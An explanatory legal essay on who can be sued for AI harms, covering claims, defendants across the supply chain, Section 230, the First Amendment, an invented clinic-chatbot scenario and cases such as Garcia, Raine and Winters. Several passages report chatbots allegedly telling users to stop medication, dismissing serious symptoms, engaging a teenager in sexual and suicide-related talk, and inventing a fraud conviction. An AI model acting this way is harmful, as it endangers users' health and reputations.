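# Who answers for AI harms: how the choice of legal claim selects the defendant

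## How a legal claim fixes who can be held responsible

Liability for AI harm is the area of law that decides who must pay, or change what they do, when an AI system injures someone. People who sue over a chatbot or a hiring tool mostly rely on law made for other problems, such as faulty goods, libel or dishonest selling. Each ground for suing is called a claim (American lawyers also say "cause of action"), and it works only against the right kind of defendant. For example, a product defect claim needs a defendant who made or sold the product, and a claim over misused personal data needs the party that decided to use the data. When several companies are involved in one AI system, the claimant's choice of claim therefore partly determines which of them ends up in court, an effect called steering.

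### The parties behind one output

Several parties usually contribute to a chatbot's answer or a hiring tool's score. Writers, photographers, websites and data brokers supply the training data, sometimes without knowing it. A developer trains the model. An application company builds a product on the model and offers it to customers, though often the developer does this itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer, such as an employer screening applicants or a police force matching faces, uses the product on other people. The user operates the system or types the prompt, and investors provide the funding.

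Terms vary among writers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for any firm that adapts a model for a particular use, including the application company, and notes that one chain may contain several such firms, working in sequence or side by side. It adds that no single party in the chain fully understands how the whole system works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. This makes it harder to sue, because a claimant has to name defendants before seeing the unpublished information.

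Investors and the people whose work went into training data, at the two ends of the chain, appear in court more often as claimants than as defendants. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) analysed 559 US federal court opinions involving AI and found investors suing in 23 and being sued in 2. On the training-data side, Concord Music Group and others sued the developer Anthropic over song lyrics.

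### Elements and roles

To win a legal claim, the claimant must prove every one of its elements. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four for negligence, the most common claim in tort (the law of wrongful injury): the defendant owed the claimant a duty, the defendant breached it, the claimant suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury. None of these requires the defendant to be a maker, seller or employer, so negligence is the most open of the common claims and can in principle reach anyone in the supply chain. In practice, the dispute is over duty and causation, because a defendant normally answers only for injuries it could reasonably have foreseen. A developer two companies away from the injured person can argue that it could not have foreseen the injury.

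In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant was careless. Product liability usually rests on strict liability, so the claimant must show that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the defendant was careless. The defect may lie in one faulty unit, in the warnings, or in the design of every unit (a design defect). The claimant must also show that the defendant sold the product and is a commercial seller of such products. An employer that only uses an AI tool on its applicants has not sold it, and neither has the person typing the prompt. Application companies fit more easily, provided the court accepts that software is a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that many courts used to reject this view, but that some now accept it where a company mass-markets an app and the harm comes from design features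 under its control. A developer may also be liable as the maker of a component.

Defamation is a false statement, spoken or written, that harms someone's reputation. A defamation claim requires a publisher, meaning whoever made the statement or passed it on. A newspaper is clearly the publisher of what it prints, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot's company publishes the chatbot's output or whether publication happens only when the user repeats it.

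Under European data protection law, the responsible party is the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR*, a guide to the General Data Protection Regulation, gives the example of a brewery that hires a payroll company. The brewery is the controller because it decides who gets paid and when, and the payroll company is the processor because it runs the IT system and stores the records. Under Article 82 of the regulation, reproduced in *CHAPTER VIII* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), a controller is liable for damage from unlawful processing, but a processor is liable only if it broke duties specific to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If several parties are responsible for the same damage, each owes the whole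 sum and can recover the others' shares afterwards. The regulation does not apply to private individuals who process data for purely personal reasons, so many ordinary chatbot users cannot be sued under it.

Consumer protection law applies to traders. Every US state has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many also prohibit unfair ones. These statutes are broad enough to cover companies that did not build any AI. Members of American health plans have used them against insurers, arguing that an insurer acts unfairly or deceptively when it lets software do the work of a reviewing doctor. The defendant in those cases is the deployer. The same is usually true in employment discrimination cases, because the law applies to employers and their agents. Whether a software vendor can be such an agent is unsettled, and the answer determines whether the company that built a hiring tool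 can be a defendant alongside the employers that used it.

The opinions that Yu and Hutson studied show some of this pattern. In discrimination cases, people affected by AI sued the organisations using it twice as often as its owners (14 opinions to 7). In data protection cases, they sued the owners nearly twice as often as the organisations using it (26 to 14). The numbers are small, and GPT-5 did most of the coding, though the researchers checked samples by hand and found high agreement.

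Sometimes nobody obviously fits the role that a legal claim describes. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so some human or company must fill every role. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled that a person, not the AI agent itself, "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking statute. Mike Masnick observed on the technology-law site Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person. Employers answer for wrongs that their employees commit on the job, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) notes that some legal scholars have drawn an analogy between that rule and responsibility for AI systems.

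Two further rules affect who sues. Standing requires the claimant to have an injury or interest that the court recognises; without it the case ends, however badly the defendant behaved. Statutory damages are a fixed sum per person or violation that a statute awards without proof of financial loss. They make small injuries worth suing over, especially when thousands of people join in one class action.

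### The course of an American case

A claimant begins a US civil case by filing a complaint, which sets out the claims, the alleged facts and the defendants. According to the journalists' guide from U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, a defendant generally has 21 days to answer. Before answering, it can file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the court lacks jurisdiction, that the claimant lacks standing, or that the complaint contains no claim that the law recognises. To decide that last argument, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would amount to a valid claim against this defendant. If the claim depends on a company having a legal role that it cannot have, the claimant may lose at this point, before either side has handed over any documents.

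Cases that are not dismissed go on to discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Either side can then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial, available when no factual dispute needs one and the law clearly favours that side. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false ChatGPT answer, ended in summary judgment for OpenAI in 2025, according to *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), a student survey of US cases. At trial, the claimant must persuade the jury that the allegations are more likely true than not. The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or by a settlement whose terms often stay private.

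A claim that survives a motion to dismiss still has to be proved. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go forward in 2025. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks. The judge also let the claims proceed against Google as a component maker, because the complaint alleged that the chatbot was built on Google's language model. The ruling was important for who can be a defendant, but nobody had proved that the design was defective or that it caused the death, and Chelle and Ahmad report that the parties later agreed to settle. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that lawsuits over health-related AI generally remained at an early stage, with no findings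 on the merits.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

American defendants have two defences that companies elsewhere mostly lack. One is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute under which an online service is not the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied. In the standard example, given by the libertarian magazine Reason, a user who defames someone on Facebook is responsible and Meta is not. Companies that carry other people's posts still escape liability for violence linked to those posts. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) reports that New York's top court ruled for the platforms over the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo.

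Section 230 fits chatbots badly because the company's own model composes the words. One lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, while conceding that no court had settled the question. A company could argue that its model only reworks what users and websites supplied, but some courts have refused protection to a company that "contributes to or shapes" the content at issue, including a data broker that compiled dossiers on people. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, dislikes that test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* found that no defendant had yet seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. It suggests that companies avoid the defence because a court might rule that AI output is not speech at all, and they would then lose First Amendment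 protection too.

Even where Section 230 applies, it now does less to end a case early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court reasoned that the statute is a defence to liability but gives no immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will have to pay for litigation they would eventually win. That cost also gives defendants a reason to settle.

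The First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, also limits what courts can award damages for. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the amendment bars tort liability for allegedly harmful speech, and compared the lawsuit to failed ones over music, films and video games, in a motion reproduced in teaching slides from George Mason University (2026). The argument also relies on users' right to receive information, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that much AI output is protected speech, but that the law can still punish the kinds of content the amendment has never covered. In October 2026, a widow suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University was arguing that free speech does not excuse the company's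 conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Both defences are strongest against claims about what a chatbot wrote. In *Garcia* the judge dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on the chatbot's expressions and kept the parts about its design. This gives claimants' lawyers a strong reason to base their claims on design, and those claims target whoever designed the chatbot.

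### Complaining to a regulator

In Europe, people usually take complaints about data to a public authority rather than a court. Under the GDPR, anyone can complain to the data protection authority where they live or work. They need not know who the controller was, because the authority can investigate and find out. It can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. Claims for compensation go to the courts. A non-profit organisation can act for the person before the authority or in court. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that a person can pursue both routes at the same time, as *Parallel, not exclusive*, a note from the law firm E+H, explains.

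Complaining to the regulator is cheap, but it can be slow. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reported in 2024 that most data protection authorities faced large numbers of complaints with too little money and staff. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court.

In the United States, state attorneys general do most of the enforcement of consumer protection statutes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats California's case against the OpenAI Foundation as a test of whether governments can hold AI companies to account with laws written for human conduct. An attorney general still has to plead a claim against a named defendant, so the choice of claim affects who can be held responsible in public suits as well as private ones.

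### Two questions about steering

The roles described above suggest that, on the same facts, changing the legal claim often changes the defendant. But claimants can plead many claims at once, and the choice of claim can change the defendant only where different companies fill the different roles. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a California complaint in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, pleaded nine claims over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI was the lead defendant, and switching between the nine would have made little difference because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product. Lawyers may also start with a defendant that can pay and then find a claim to fit.

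Many such choices, and the rulings and settlements that follow, may amount to de facto governance, meaning rules that companies follow although no legislature enacted them. Yu and Hutson think federal courts already produce a "piecemeal" form of AI governance, in which outcomes depend more on which harms existing law recognises than on where AI does harm. Their evidence consists of written federal opinions, so it leaves out state courts and cases that settled without an opinion. Opinions also don't show whether any company changed its product. Rules made outside a legislature are not unusual, since judges developed much of tort law case by case.

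Some legislatures have begun to name the responsible party, as Colorado did in a 2026 law that divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers whose non-binding texts American courts often follow. In October 2024 it approved a project, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to draft principles based on existing tort law for assigning responsibility for AI harm. The project's listed participants include sitting judges and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

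## Choosing a claim: one incident pleaded five ways

In this invented incident, a clinic in the United States offers its patients a chat assistant on its website. A start-up built the assistant on a language model from a large AI laboratory, so the laboratory is the developer, the start-up is the application company and the clinic is the deployer. A patient asks the assistant about side effects, and it tells her to stop taking her heart medicine. She stops and is in hospital within a week. When another user asks about her by name, the assistant falsely answers that she has been convicted of fraud. The start-up keeps her chats to train later versions. It also advertises the assistant as clinically safe, and the clinic repeats the phrase on its website.

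The medical part of this story closely resembles real lawsuits. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reports that she allegedly went from 400 milligrams a day to none, and that no court has yet tested whether this contributed to her death. The invented patient could sue more parties than Wan's parents did.

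### Four questions for each claim

| Claim | Who fits the role? | What fault must the patient show? | Which early defence threatens? | What remedy follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The start-up as maker, and the laboratory as maker of a component | A defect in the design or warnings, without proof of carelessness | The assistant is a service, or its answer is protected speech | Compensation for the injury, sometimes with punitive damages |
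| Defamation | Whoever published the false statement, most likely the start-up | At least carelessness about whether it was true | Section 230, or a denial that the company published anything | Compensation for harm to her reputation |
| Data protection | Whoever decided to keep the chats, or let them go | Unlawful use of the data; some US statutes also require carelessness | No standing, or consent in the terms of service | A fixed sum per person where a statute sets one; deletion of the data |
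| Consumer protection | The start-up and the clinic, which both advertised | A statement likely to mislead, usually without proof of intent | She never saw the advertisement, or lost no money by it | A refund or an order to stop; damages in some states |
| Negligence by the clinic | The clinic | Carelessness in choosing, setting up or checking the assistant | The clinic's conduct did not cause the injury, or she missed a special step for malpractice suits | Compensation for the injury, up to any state cap |

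Only the product liability and negligence claims are mainly about the hospital stay. The others concern her reputation, her data and the advertising, and would usually bring her little compensation for the injury itself. The effect of the claim on who gets sued is therefore clearest in the choice between product liability, which leads to the start-up and the laboratory, and negligence, which here leads to the clinic.

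Whether product liability or negligence fits better depends on what went wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies product liability to accidents caused by flawed design, programming or instructions, and negligence to those caused by a human driver's error in a partly automated car. If the assistant would have given the same advice at any clinic, the fault lies in its design. But if the start-up supplied it only for booking appointments and the clinic's manager switched on medical questions, the clinic looks careless, and the start-up can say its product wasn't meant to be used that way. The patient can't know which happened until she sees the clinic's settings and emails, which she normally gets only in discovery.

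The boundary is also less firm than the table suggests. *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, expects claimants to try bringing product claims against the business that brands and deploys a system as well as against its suppliers. If the clinic had put its own name on the assistant, her lawyer would have a reason to try a product claim against the clinic.

Data protection law can lead to different defendants in different places, even on the same facts. If the clinic were in Europe, it would normally be the controller of the chats it uses for treatment, and the start-up would be its processor. But a start-up that keeps chats to train its own product becomes a controller for that use, because it has chosen the purpose itself, so the patient has a direct claim against it. California's medical confidentiality statute, as published on Justia, lets a patient recover $1,000 from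 a person or entity that negligently "released" her records, even if she suffered no actual damage. Keeping the chats is not obviously a release. Her better argument is that the clinic released them by letting the start-up have them for training, so the California claim leads first to the clinic.

The consumer claim is difficult because she paid nothing for the assistant. In a real case, Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT reassured him about symptoms that ended in a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, treats his personal data as the price he paid. Under California's unfair competition statute, it asks for his money back and for court orders, including orders to destroy the GPT-4o model and to pause OpenAI's consumer health products until outside auditors find them safe.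 Few injury claims could lead to orders of that kind, so a claimant who mainly wants the product changed has a reason to plead consumer protection even if it brings in little money.

### The lawyer's arithmetic

American injury lawyers commonly work for a contingent fee, which is a share of what the client recovers and nothing if the client loses. The lawyer also advances the costs of experts, documents and witnesses. So before taking a case, the lawyer has to estimate whether the likely fee will cover those costs. The figures in the next table are all invented.

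| | Product claim over the injury | Class action over the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving a motion to dismiss | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of recovering money after that | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sum at stake | $2,000,000 | $1,000 × 50,000 people = $50,000,000 |
| Expected recovery | $400,000 | $15,000,000 |
| Lawyer's one-third fee | $133,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Lawyer's costs | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |
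| Expected result for the lawyer | Loss of $167,000 | Gain of $3,500,000 |

The expected recovery is the sum at stake multiplied by both chances, which is 0.5 × 0.4 × $2,000,000 for the injury and 0.6 × 0.5 × $50,000,000 for the data. If the odds and costs stayed the same, the lawyer would break even on the injury case at $4,500,000 and on the class action at 15,000 people. One person suing alone over her chats would bring the lawyer an expected fee of $100, so no lawyer would take the case.

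On these numbers, the woman who nearly died has trouble finding a lawyer, even though a lawyer will represent 50,000 people who may never have noticed what happened to their chats. The data claim also changes the defendant, because it targets whoever holds many people's chats. A single clinic may have a few thousand patients, but a start-up that supplies many clinics can easily pass 15,000. A small start-up can't pay $50,000,000, though, so if it has little money or insurance, the lawyer will look for a claim that also reaches the laboratory.

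The injury result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the lawyer spends $50,000 before the ruling on a motion to dismiss and the other $250,000 only if the case survives, the expected cost falls to $175,000. Many fee agreements also repay the lawyer's costs out of a successful recovery, which is worth another $60,000 here (a one-in-five chance of getting back $300,000). With both changes the case comes out about $18,000 ahead on average, though the lawyer still has a four-in-five chance of losing everything spent on it. The class action would remain profitable unless its expected fee fell by more than 70 per cent.

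Lawyers turn away good cases for this reason. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) combines a national survey of US attorneys with insurance claims data. It concludes that 95 per cent of malpractice victims will find it extremely difficult to get a lawyer unless their damages are much larger than is typical for their injury. It also cites research suggesting that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence file a claim. ProPublica, reporting on the survey, quotes a Pennsylvania lawyer from a separate study who turned down "clearly meritorious cases all the time" because they were not worth enough. The survey is more than a decade old and does not concern AI, but the way these lawyers earn their fees has not changed much.

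Most of the lawyers would reject a valid malpractice case worth less than $250,000, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *medical liability system presents hurdles to injured patients*. The patient's $2,000,000 in the invented example is far above that, but if she had gone home after two days with a $60,000 bill, probably nobody would be sued. Her product claim is unattractive because it has a 0.5 chance of dismissal, as courts have not settled whether an assistant is a product, and because experts who can explain a language model to a jury are expensive. An ordinary negligence claim against the clinic avoids or reduces both problems, and clinics usually carry insurance. So a lawyer who takes her case alone may well sue the clinic and not the companies that built the assistant.

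The calculation can reverse when many patients have the same injury. Suppose that $240,000 of the $300,000 goes on proving that the design is defective, and $60,000 on each patient's own medical evidence. Ten patients can share the design evidence, so their cases cost $840,000 together and bring expected fees of about $1,333,000. This works only against a defendant common to all ten, either the start-up or the laboratory, because evidence that one clinic was careless is no use against another. K&L Gates notes that California courts are already coordinating several suits against OpenAI, and that this may help claimants gather evidence about its design choices and testing.

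The class actions in Yu and Hutson's study of federal opinions fit the arithmetic fairly well. Of the 37 they found, 25 relied on consumer protection statutes, 16 on privacy claims and 9 on tort, with some relying on more than one. The arithmetic doesn't apply to some cases, because a lawyer on a salary or a grant does not need a fee to cover the costs. An institute at Temple University, for example, is among the organisations representing Winters.

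### Where the choice goes wrong

A claim can describe the harm well and still fit none of the possible defendants. Malpractice matches the complaint that the assistant gave bad medical advice, but the claim requires a professional who treated the patient. No doctor wrote the advice, the start-up never took her on as a patient, and the assistant can't be sued. That leaves the clinic, which will argue that none of its own clinicians was involved.

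Winters had no clinic to sue, so his lawyers turned to licensing law to sue OpenAI. They plead that OpenAI broke California's ban on practising medicine without a certificate. Under a California rule of evidence, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant has to rebut. They also rely on a newer section that applies to anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system whose wording implies that a licensed professional is giving the advice. That section identifies the responsible party more clearly than older law does. However, it took effect around 1 January 2026, and Winters collapsed in July 2025, so OpenAI will probably reply that it did not yet apply. OpenAI has publicly responded to the suit by saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

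Other choices run into an immunity that different wording would have avoided. If the patient pleads that the assistant's false statement about a fraud conviction repeated a rumour from an online forum, she is saying that somebody else supplied the information, and the start-up will invoke Section 230. That defence is much weaker if she pleads that the model made the conviction up. She may not know which is true, and she shouldn't guess in the direction that helps the defendant. Similarly, a product claim about the sentence "stop taking it" invites a free speech defence, so claimants increasingly write about guardrails, default settings and the lack of any route to a human, as K&L Gates describes. The clinic could also be immune if a city or county runs it, because American governments can be sued for negligence only where a statute allows it, and often only after the claimant has given notice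 within a short deadline.

Arbitration is the easiest of these problems to miss. The terms of online services often send disputes to a private arbitrator and rule out class actions. If the patient clicked to accept such terms, the start-up can ask the judge to send her claims to arbitration. Her choice of claim matters because if she sues on the promises in the contract, she will struggle to argue that its arbitration clause doesn't bind her. If the fraud statement had been about a man who had never used the assistant, his defamation claim would normally stay in court because he would have accepted no terms. Arbitration clauses do the most damage to claims over small sums. Her injury claim would still be worth $2,000,000 in arbitration, but the data case would split into 50,000 separate disputes with an expected fee of $100 each. The later discussion of suits against several defendants covers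 the arbitration cases that courts have decided so far.

### Pleading several claims at once

Her lawyer does not have to pick one claim. Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party plead "as many separate claims or defenses as it has, regardless of consistency". The Eleventh Circuit (2016), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that a trial judge was wrong to refuse to let a claimant plead in the alternative. It quoted a standard treatise's explanation that contradictory statements are not necessarily dishonest, because a party may have genuine doubts after a reasonable inquiry.

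The patient has that kind of doubt. She can plead that the assistant was defective when it left the start-up, and in the alternative that it was sound and the clinic set it up badly. They can't both be wholly true, but she doesn't have the settings or emails she would need to choose between them. If she sues only the clinic, it will blame the start-up, which won't be there to answer, and the time limit for suing the start-up may run out while they argue. Suing both gives each a reason to produce evidence against the other.

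The law is uncertain too. Nobody knows whether her judge will treat the assistant as a product, so she pleads strict liability and adds negligence in case the judge does not. Winters's lawyers hedge on the same question by calling ChatGPT "a mass-market product and/or product-like software". They also plead the two licensing statutes "independently and in the alternative", so they can rely on the older one if the newer one came too late to apply.

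Losing a claim is also cheap in the United States, where each side normally pays its own lawyers whoever wins. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, so a weak extra claim can be expensive. But American courts can punish lawyers for bringing claims with no reasonable basis, and the patient can't collect twice for the same hospital stay, even if she wins on several claims. If she starts in a state court and adds a claim under a federal statute, the defendants can also usually move the whole case to a federal court, which her lawyer may have been trying to avoid.

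Winters pleads eight claims, seven of them against all the defendants: three OpenAI companies, Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. The other claim is aimed at Altman alone and alleges that he personally took over safety work before GPT-4o's release and did it carelessly. The list of defendants is the same as in the *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, an earlier suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Winters is alive, yet his complaint asks for "survival damages", which belong to a dead person's estate, and refers in one place to a "fatal injury". That suggests his lawyers adapted it from a death case, and they may have copied the list of defendants too.

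## Suing over injury or death

The Raines' suit, which Winters's lawyers seem to have used as a model, is one of dozens in which people blame a chatbot for a death or a mental breakdown. Families usually complain first about what the chatbot wrote, but their lawyers mostly plead a bad design. Section 230 and the First Amendment are weaker obstacles to a design claim, which is brought against the company that built the system and had a duty to make it reasonably safe, rather than against the user.

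### From a speed filter to a jury verdict

The theory took hold online mainly through a lawsuit over a car crash. In May 2017 three young men, the 17-year-old driver and two passengers, died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour. Minutes earlier, one of the passengers had used Snapchat's Speed Filter, which printed the user's speed on a photo. Many users suspected that the app rewarded photos taken at 100 miles an hour or more. The passengers' parents sued Snap, the company behind the app, for negligent design, alleging that it knew or should have known of this suspicion.

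In *Lemmon v. Snap*, Wardlaw (2021), writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, reversed a trial judge's dismissal of the case under Section 230. The statute protects a company only if it provides an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else supplied the information. Wardlaw found that Snap met only the first condition. A manufacturer's duty not to design a product that puts people at unreasonable risk is separate from a publisher's work of reviewing and editing material and deciding what to post. Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted.

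Snap objected that the claim depended on users telling each other how fast they were going. Wardlaw answered that nearly everything a company like Snap is involved in would not happen without publishing, and that this can't turn every claim into one about publishing. She added in a footnote that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the boys other users' photos of speeding. She left open whether the filter had caused the crash, because the trial judge had not decided that.

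Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling went. *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out two readings. In the broad one, Section 230 never blocks a claim about defective design. In the narrower one, which the post treats as more likely, the statute still applies whenever the alleged defect produces content from users. EFF, a digital rights group, also reads the case narrowly, stressing that the court distinguished earlier suits in which claimants blamed a site's design for harm that came from other people's posts. Techdirt's *Why The Ninth Circuit's Decision In Lemmon V. Snap Is Wrong* rejects the result, arguing that the filter only helped users record a fact, that Snapchat had warned them not to "snap and drive", and that the parents' theory depended on what a user chose to say.

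Lawyers for young social media users then brought thousands of similar suits. Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026* describes two sets of them, one in federal court in Oakland under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and one in state court in Los Angeles under Judge Carolyn Kuhl. In 2023 both judges had to decide what counted as design. Gonzalez Rogers considered the alleged defects one by one and let product liability claims proceed over functions she found comparable to physical goods. Kuhl dismissed the strict liability claims because she did not regard a platform as a product, but she let the claimants sue for negligence over how the apps worked.

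Kuhl's first bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth, ended in March 2026 with a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. The jury found both companies negligent in a claim brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. At trial, Kuhl kept the distinction she had drawn earlier. Jurors could consider features such as endless scrolling, but they could not hold the companies responsible for the posts and videos the claimant had seen.

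The verdict settles little about chatbots. A jury's decision binds no other court, and because this one rested on negligence, it did not require a finding that an app is a product. Social media companies also show people what other users have posted, so Kuhl could readily separate the design of the apps from users' posts. A chatbot company supplies both the design and the words, which weakens its Section 230 defence but means that a judge who wants to separate the two must do so within a single company's system.

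### What the *Garcia* judge called a product

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots playing characters. He died by suicide about ten months later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was aimed at Setzer and his mother wasn't present.

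Florida's strict liability law does not define "product". The legal text it follows gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway found from earlier cases that courts generally refuse to treat ideas or expressions as products. They had rejected claims that a video game inspired a stabbing and that Dungeons & Dragons books caused harm. But in 2022 a Florida trial court ruled that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff alleged that the app was defective because it distracted the driver, not because of any idea in it.

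Garcia's complaint contained allegations of both sorts. She objected to sexual conversations and to what the characters wrote about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report a problem, gave users no means of excluding indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Setzer might have come to harm through the conversations, she wrote, but they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". (The EU has avoided this argument by listing software as a product in its revised product liability directive.)

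It is odd to class the mannerisms as design, because the complaint's examples were written stutters and filler sounds such as "Uhm", which are text like everything else the characters produced. Conway did not explain why they counted as design.

Conway held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to agree at that stage. The defendants had compared the chatbot with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how it resembled them. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform hands its decisions to a language model. Garcia had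 gone further, arguing that predicted text is not speech at all and that the Constitution would not protect output of this kind even if it were, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Conway ruled on neither point, so the company could have raised the defence again later in the case.

### How Google and the founders stayed in

Google had neither made nor distributed the app. It argued that investing in Character Technologies and selling it cloud computing did not make Google liable. Conway kept Google in the case on allegations that it had made a component of the app and helped Character Technologies.

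A component maker is liable for harm if its component was defective, or if it substantially helped build the component into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying model while they worked at Google. Conway said it would not be enough that the start-up had used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips.

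To prove aiding and abetting, Garcia would have needed to show that Google actually knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. To show knowledge, she pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of its chatbot model, and to Google's refusal to release that model when the two founders asked. On substantial help, Conway distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter escaped liability for terrorists' use of its site, because Twitter's service was open to everyone, while Google had allegedly adapted its services to the start-up. Google later paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the start-up's model and rehired the founders.

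The component theory has a weakness in suits against developers. Google's alleged component was a language model, which has no sign-up page or parental controls, so only the company that ran the app could be liable for missing age checks. The defect Conway tied to the model was its human-like manner, which allegedly led Setzer to read too much into its text. Of the alleged defects, this one is closest to the words themselves, and so the most exposed to a speech defence.

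The founders remained defendants on a narrower ground. Garcia conceded that Florida's ordinary rules gave the court no power over them. She relied instead on an exception for shareholders who dominate and misuse a company so badly that the law treats owner and company as one. Conway thought Garcia's allegations could conceivably support that exception, so she gave her time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. Conway did not decide whether either man had himself been careless.

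Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. A trial judge's order does not bind other courts, so its influence depends on whether later judges find it convincing. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that the ruling will encourage more suits and suggests that early wins like this may give claimants false hope. The reasoning about Google became more valuable to families with later claims when Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026.

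### *Raine* and the coordinated California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They pleaded strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and a breach of California's unfair competition statute, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but allegedly chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. A design allegation like this helps claimants because it suggests that the company already had a safer design.

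In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI focused on causation. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a full reading of his chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

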